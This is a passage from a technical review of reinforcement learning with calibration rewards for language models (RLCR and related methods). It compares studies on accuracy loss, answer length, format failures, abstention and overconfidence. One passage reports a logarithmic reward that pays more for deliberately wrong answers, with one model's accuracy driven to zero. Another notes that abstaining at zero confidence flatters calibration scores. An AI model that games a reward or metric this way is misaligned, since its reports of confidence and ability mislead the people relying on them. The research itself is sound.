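Wang's figures for the RLCR models' confidence are contradictory. A plot of the RLCR model's confidences has a mean of 23% and a median of 1%. On MATH-500, however, the model was right 88.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.065, all of it from overconfidence, which implies an average confidence of about 95%. The plot may cover a different set of answers. Without knowing how confident the model was on each benchmark, we cannot use this rerun to test whether low confidence slowed its learning.

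*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that call outside tools, suggests that the Brier reward may make learning depend heavily on the mix of training questions, because the lowest reward for a right answer and the highest reward for a wrong one are both zero. It proposes a reward of at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one, so that even a right answer with 0% confidence scores clearly higher than an error.

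Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, which allows a limited comparison. RLCR lost 2.0 points of accuracy on mathematics after training on Big-Math and 1.6 points on HotpotQA after training on HotpotQA. The type of question made little difference to the loss. However, both datasets were of moderate difficulty, and Lee and Lee had removed the easiest problems from Big-Math, so these runs do not show what happens with a much harder or easier mix.

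### The starting model

Lee and Lee's three Big-Math comparisons are the best evidence on how the starting model affects the loss of accuracy, because they used the same data and training settings. The distilled Llama model lost the most and Qwen3-8B the least, however one averages the benchmarks. Ma's three models lost similar amounts on mathematics (3.9, 4.5 and 3.5 points), although the accuracy of the correctness-only models ranged from 14% to 64%. One training run per model and reward is too few to tell whether some models are more prone to losing accuracy than others.

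The starting model may matter because reinforcement learning can learn only from confidence values that the model samples. Another team, also named Wang and colleagues, makes this point in a study of the confidence values that models prefer before training. If a model writes "95%" after nearly every answer, the calibration reward has few other values to reinforce. If every attempt in a group states the same confidence above zero, dividing by the standard deviation makes RLCR's advantages identical to those of correctness-only training.

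*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with an RLCR-style reward and 32 attempts per question. None of its configurations changed the model's stated confidence, which stayed between 91% and 93% on average in the longest run, of 437 steps. The paper describes the runs as lightly tuned and did not train a correctness-only model for comparison. A similar experiment with such a model would probably have shown no loss of accuracy, but only because the calibration reward had no effect.

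### Normalisation and training length

The differences in accuracy do not consistently follow the choice of algorithm. Damani and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation and saw almost no loss. Ma's and Wang's groups kept it and saw average losses of 3.9 and 1.1 points, respectively. Tan and colleagues dropped it and still lost two points on the easiest third of DeepMath. Lee and Lee say only that they used GRPO, not whether they kept the division.

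*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) drops the division on the grounds that it can amplify small differences in Brier reward and make the updates unstable. These effects could plausibly hurt accuracy, but the best controlled evidence concerns calibration. In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial forecasting task, dropping the division improved calibration and left accuracy unchanged. However, accuracy in that task required only a forecast on the right side of 50%, so the result is weak evidence about problems that require reasoning. No rerun compares RLCR with and without the division on the same model and data.

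Training length has received even less attention. Ma's group compared their mathematics models after 120 steps, Wang's group trained for 600, and Lee and Lee made one pass through their data. These training lengths are not directly comparable because the batch sizes differ. None of the three studies shows whether RLCR would have caught up if trained longer.

A comparison of final checkpoints depends partly on when the researchers stopped training. In the run on TriviaQA, accuracy on the training questions, averaged over windows of about 43 steps, rose from 72% to 81%, fell to 69% and then rose again to 79%. Each full window covered several hundred questions, so chance differences between the questions should move the average by only a point or two. The larger swings probably came from changes in the model's ability during training or from an uneven ordering of the questions.

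### A related test on multiple-choice decisions

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a paper largely from Amazon by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, tests a different calibration term from RLCR's at three model sizes. The models reason about a multiple-choice question and then write one letter or label, called the decision token. The probability of that token serves as the confidence.

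Before training, this probability carried almost no information. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, and on CommonsenseQA the decision token's probability was above 0.99 in between 97.6% and 99.9% of them. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to the new option in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token evidently depends on which option the reasoning reached, and its probability doesn't indicate whether the reasoning is sound.

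The researchers therefore replaced that token's correctness advantage with a loss that moves its probability towards 1 if the answer is right, and towards an equal share for every option if it is wrong. This resembles DCPO's mask. However, the target is slightly too high. With five options and a 60% chance of being right, the average target is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so even perfect training would leave the model somewhat overconfident.

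They trained Qwen3 models separately on CommonsenseQA and on a content moderation dataset from OpenAI, using 500 examples for each. They also tested the CommonsenseQA models on OpenBookQA and the content moderation models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. Each cell shows accuracy after training on correctness alone, then accuracy after training with the added term.

| Test set | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
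|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% / 73.7% | 81.8% / 79.2% | 83.8% / 82.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.2% / 88.3% | 92.8% / 93.7% | 94.4% / 95.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 87.8% / 88.6% | 89.0% / 89.6% | 88.8% / 88.5% |
| XSTest | 79.8% / 80.0% | 87.8% / 87.6% | 86.2% / 88.7% |

ECE fell in all 12 comparisons. Accuracy rose in eight and fell in four, for an average gain of 0.3 points, and most of the changes look like noise. Raising the weight of the calibration term tenfold did not steadily lower the smallest model's accuracy. These results are more favourable than the RLCR reruns, as one would expect if keeping the calibration term away from the reasoning protects accuracy. But they are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its test-set score and trained each model only once.

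### Whether the loss shrinks in larger models

If limited capacity causes part of the loss, the loss should shrink as models grow. Ma's Qwen3-14B, the largest RLCR model in these reruns with a correctness-only comparison, lost 4.5 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 3.9. The difference is too small to suggest a trend. The Amazon study shows no clear trend with size either. On CommonsenseQA, its smallest model lost nothing and its middle one lost the most.

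Models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters are a narrow basis for predictions about the much larger models that leading companies sell. Yaldiz and colleagues cite legal and computational constraints as the reason they stopped at 8 billion. The larger models also solve most of the problems in these benchmarks, and their developers train them for far longer and on many kinds of task at once. An accuracy loss that comes from slow learning on hard questions might disappear with that much training, or it might move to harder questions.

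## Side effects beyond accuracy on the trained task

A calibration reward can change how much the model writes, how often it refuses to answer and how it behaves on unfamiliar questions, even when it leaves accuracy on the trained task intact. Some of these changes come from the reward itself, and others from the prompt, output format or preliminary training that researchers introduce with it.

### Longer answers

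The RLCR model's answers to HotpotQA questions averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the correctness-only model. Damani and colleagues ran both models with and without the written analysis of uncertainty, which helps separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of the training.

| Training | Analysis written | Tokens, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Tokens, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
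|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 0.37 | 142 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 221 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 0.09 | 179 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 300 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the analysis adds 132 to 136 tokens with either training method, while RLCR training adds only 21 to 25. On the other datasets, the analysis adds 79 tokens to the correctness-only model's answers and 121 to the RLCR model's, so RLCR training may also teach the model to write longer analyses. Responses grew gradually longer during RLCR training.

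The calibration gain comes mostly from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still has an ECE of 0.09 and an accuracy of 61.7%, against 62.1% with it. A developer who pays for every token can drop the analysis and keep most of the benefit. The analysis more than doubles the length of HotpotQA solutions because they are short, but 136 extra tokens would add only 7% to a 2,000-token mathematics solution.

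The analyses contain some usable information. Damani's group trained some classifiers to predict correctness from the correctness-only model's responses, and others from RLCR's responses with the confidence number removed. The two kinds did about equally well at seven billion parameters, but at 0.5 and 1.5 billion, the classifiers that read the analyses were better calibrated. Apparently, a small classifier benefits from having a solution's weak points spelled out because it is less able than a large one to find them itself.

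### The supervised warm-up

On mathematics problems, RLCR's analyses tended to be generic and seldom mentioned specific steps. To improve them, the researchers had the untrained model solve 500 problems and had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write an analysis of each solution. They trained the model to imitate these examples before starting RLCR. Accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, but accuracy on five datasets from other fields fell from 50.9% with plain RLCR to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

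A formatting habit explains most of this apparent forgetting, though some real forgetting may remain. Every problem in the model's reinforcement learning data had a numerical answer, and the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. When the researchers added a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there, accuracy rose to 49.8%, recovering six of the seven points lost relative to plain RLCR.

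The calibration reward is unlikely to be the main cause, because the model trained with plain RLCR had the same reward and problems but did not develop the habit. The reward may still have contributed, since no model had both the warm-up and correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues report the new prompt's effect only for this model, and it might have helped the others too.

### Format failures

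Output format can matter more than the choice between safe rewards. Tan and colleagues tested untrained Qwen2.5-3B with two formats, JSON (a structured format with named fields) and XML-style tags. Accuracy on BigMath was 25.3% with JSON and 56.4% with tags, but on HotpotQA it was 44.0% with JSON and 4.8% with tags. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 1,000 of its own JSON responses, rewritten with tags, which taught it the new format and left accuracy close to the JSON level.

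Tan and colleagues skipped this step for Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy on DeepMath was 45.3% after correctness-only training and 78.7% after training with a logarithmic score of weight 1. The higher figure is unexpected because this logarithmic reward can pay more for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest attempt, and training Qwen2.5-3B with it on the same dataset reduced accuracy to zero. They attribute the unusual calibration results in these runs to high rates of invalid formatting. The 33-point difference is therefore poor evidence that calibration rewards improve mathematical ability.

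The scoring of invalid responses may have favoured some rewards. The training program treated an unreadable answer as a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Apart from the loss of a 0.5 formatting bonus, such an answer received no penalty under the correctness reward but a penalty of 5.3 under the logarithmic one, which gave the model a much stronger reason to keep to the format. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Overconfidence-1000 penalised such an answer by only 0.17 and reached 71.4% accuracy, while Overconfidence-1 penalised it by 0.79 and reached 51.3%.

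### Abstaining without being asked

Tan's prompts asked for an answer and a confidence, without offering the option to abstain. After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-4B still abstained on a quarter of the HotpotQA questions that were missing both needed paragraphs, almost the same rate as before training. Correctness-only training, which gives a stronger incentive to attempt unlikely answers, mostly eliminated these abstentions.

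Most of the attempts it gave up would have failed. Compared with the correctness-only model, the Brier model attempted 19 points fewer of these questions and got 2.4 points fewer right, so roughly one in eight of the missing attempts would have been correct. (This is only approximate, because it compares two separately trained models.)

Many users would prefer an "I don't know" to a guess with such poor odds. But abstentions can make calibration look better than it is. Tan's grading counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so a model that abstains and states 0% confidence has predicted the outcome perfectly. In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-3B trained with the logarithmic score of weight 1 had an accuracy of 2% on the hardest HotpotQA questions, but an AUROC of 0.98 and an ECE of 0.02. Measuring calibration only on attempted answers would avoid this problem.

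The low confidence can also confuse a reader. "Not enough information, 0% confident" sounds as if the model is unsure whether information is missing, when it may be quite sure. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should state high confidence that a question is unanswerable or guess with confidence near zero.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Tan and colleagues arrange their safe rewards on a spectrum. Correctness-only training is at the overconfident end, followed by the Overconfidence rewards, the Brier reward and the Underconfidence rewards, with the Brier-log hybrid at the other end. All except the correctness reward favour honest confidence, but they differ in how much a mistake in either direction costs. If E(c, p) is the expected reward for stating c when the true probability is p, the cost is

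E(p, p) − E(c, p)

For the Brier reward this is (c − p)², so overstating and understating confidence by the same amount carry the same penalty. The table gives the penalty for an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

| Reward | Cost of stating 70% | Cost of stating 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Brier, weight 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
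| Underconfidence-4 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

A model that always found the best confidence would behave the same under every reward in the table except the first, so the lean matters only because training is imperfect. Overconfidence-1000 also has very small penalties in both directions, so it does little to correct a model that starts out overconfident.

The next table shows average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath. Positive numbers mean overconfidence. The difficulty levels are based on how often Llama 3.1 8B solved each problem.

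| Reward | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +32 | +4 | +24 | +66 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | +18 | −6 | +11 | +49 |
| Overconfidence-4 | +4 | −15 | −3 | +29 |
| Brier, weight 1 | +2 | −9 | −3 | +19 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −12 | −11 | +11 |
| Brier-log hybrid | +1 | −10 | −5 | +17 |

Overconfidence falls along the spectrum, but most of the change happens by Overconfidence-4. Beyond that, the differences over all problems are a few points and do not follow the expected order exactly. The Brier model has an ECE of 0.02 on the full test set but 0.19 on the hard problems, because it is underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones. A user who mostly asks hard questions would find it considerably overconfident.

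A reward that leans towards underconfidence can still produce an overconfident model. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, Qwen3-4B was overconfident by 15 points with the Brier reward and by 18 with the hybrid reward.

### Confidence that clumps at the extremes

In Ma's experiments, RLCR's stated confidences clustered near 0% and 100%. But on HotpotQA, the stated confidences of Damani's RLCR model covered the whole range, with many between 40% and 80%, and its accuracy at each level was close to the stated confidence.

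Ma and colleagues argue that training on single right-or-wrong outcomes pushes models towards overly sharp confidences. This is true of the absolute distance between confidence and outcome, the loss they analyse in their argument for using group accuracy. Its expected value is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c

which is a straight line in c. The best confidence is therefore 0% whenever p is below one half and 100% whenever it is above. But RLCR uses the squared distance, whose expected value is lowest at c = p however noisy the individual outcomes are. Single outcomes alone therefore do not explain why RLCR's confidences clumped.

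The training algorithm is a more likely cause. Ma's group kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which had pushed forecasts to 1% and 99% in Bereket and Leskovec's experiment, while Damani's group dropped it. The questions also differed. When a paragraph is missing, a model often has to choose between a few plausible answers, so intermediate confidence is appropriate. Ma's mathematics problems may have included more that the model nearly always or nearly never solved, which would justify some of the extreme confidences.

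Some of these extreme confidences must have been unjustified, though. If every stated confidence were 0% or 100%, the ECE would equal the share of answers the model was certain about but misjudged. RLCR's ECE of 0.139 in Ma's tests would then correspond to about one answer in seven. Training RLCR on the same mathematics problems with and without the division would show how much of the clumping comes from the algorithm.

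### What a model learns when it learns confidence

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found evidence in ten open models that a model can learn both to recognise topics on which it tends to fail and to detect when it assigns similar probabilities to several answers. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in training. Training raised the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73.

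They then compared the predictions with the consistency of each model's answers. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / log(number of options)

Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its accuracy on the question is 97% if the preferred option is right and 1% if it is wrong. Its consistency is 0.88 either way, so a confidence based on consistency would be equally high.

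Away from the training data, confidence usually tracked the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy. On medical topics held out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the chance level with four options. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence again tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency as questions became less similar to the training data.

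Such a model can still be well calibrated on average, because a competent model's consistent answers are mostly right. But calibration training may do little about wrong answers that the model gives consistently in fields the training did not cover. Asking again is also weak protection against these errors, because the model may repeat the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two untuned models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three extra answers repeated the mistake for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, though these numbers are tiny.

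Yax and colleagues used supervised training on questions that the models answered without reasoning, so their result may not carry over fully to RLCR. An RLCR model produces its confidence with its solution in context, and may detect an error there. But its confidence still transfers imperfectly. Damani's HotpotQA-trained model was right 12% of the time on SimpleQA and 91% on CommonsenseQA. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second, a difference of only 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. Consistent errors are probably not the main reason for this mismatch, since a model guessing at obscure facts would often guess differently each time.

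### High confidence in contradictory answers

If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in the different answers it gives should add up to at most 100%. Damani and colleagues checked this by sampling several responses to each question, averaging the confidence for each distinct answer, and adding the averages. Suppose a model is asked for a year and answers "1912" twice, with 80% and 90% confidence, "1914" once with 70%, and "1921" once with 60%. The averages are 85%, 70% and 60%, which add up to 215%, so at least some confidences are much too high.

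On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidence levels for its distinct answers to a question added up to totals clustered around 100%. On datasets it wasn't trained on, the totals were often above 100%, though closer to it than those of the model trained only on correctness. A model that always states 100% confidence has a total of 400% if it gives four different answers.

The RLCR reward does not directly prevent such contradictions, because it scores each confidence against that attempt's own outcome without comparing confidences across answers. They can occur even when ECE is low. For example, a model might split its attempts at one question evenly between two answers, one of them right, and state 70% confidence in each. The two confidences add up to 140%, and the model is right on 50% of these attempts. If it also states 70% on an equal number of attempts at other questions and is right on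 90% of those, its overall ECE is zero.

Checking the totals requires several samples, so someone who sees a single response will not notice the problem. The check also misses consistent errors, since the total can never exceed 100% if a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Dividing each confidence by the total would remove the contradiction in the example and leave "1912" with about 40%. But this assumes that one of the sampled answers is right, and none was right for most questions in Puri's three-answer HotpotQA test.
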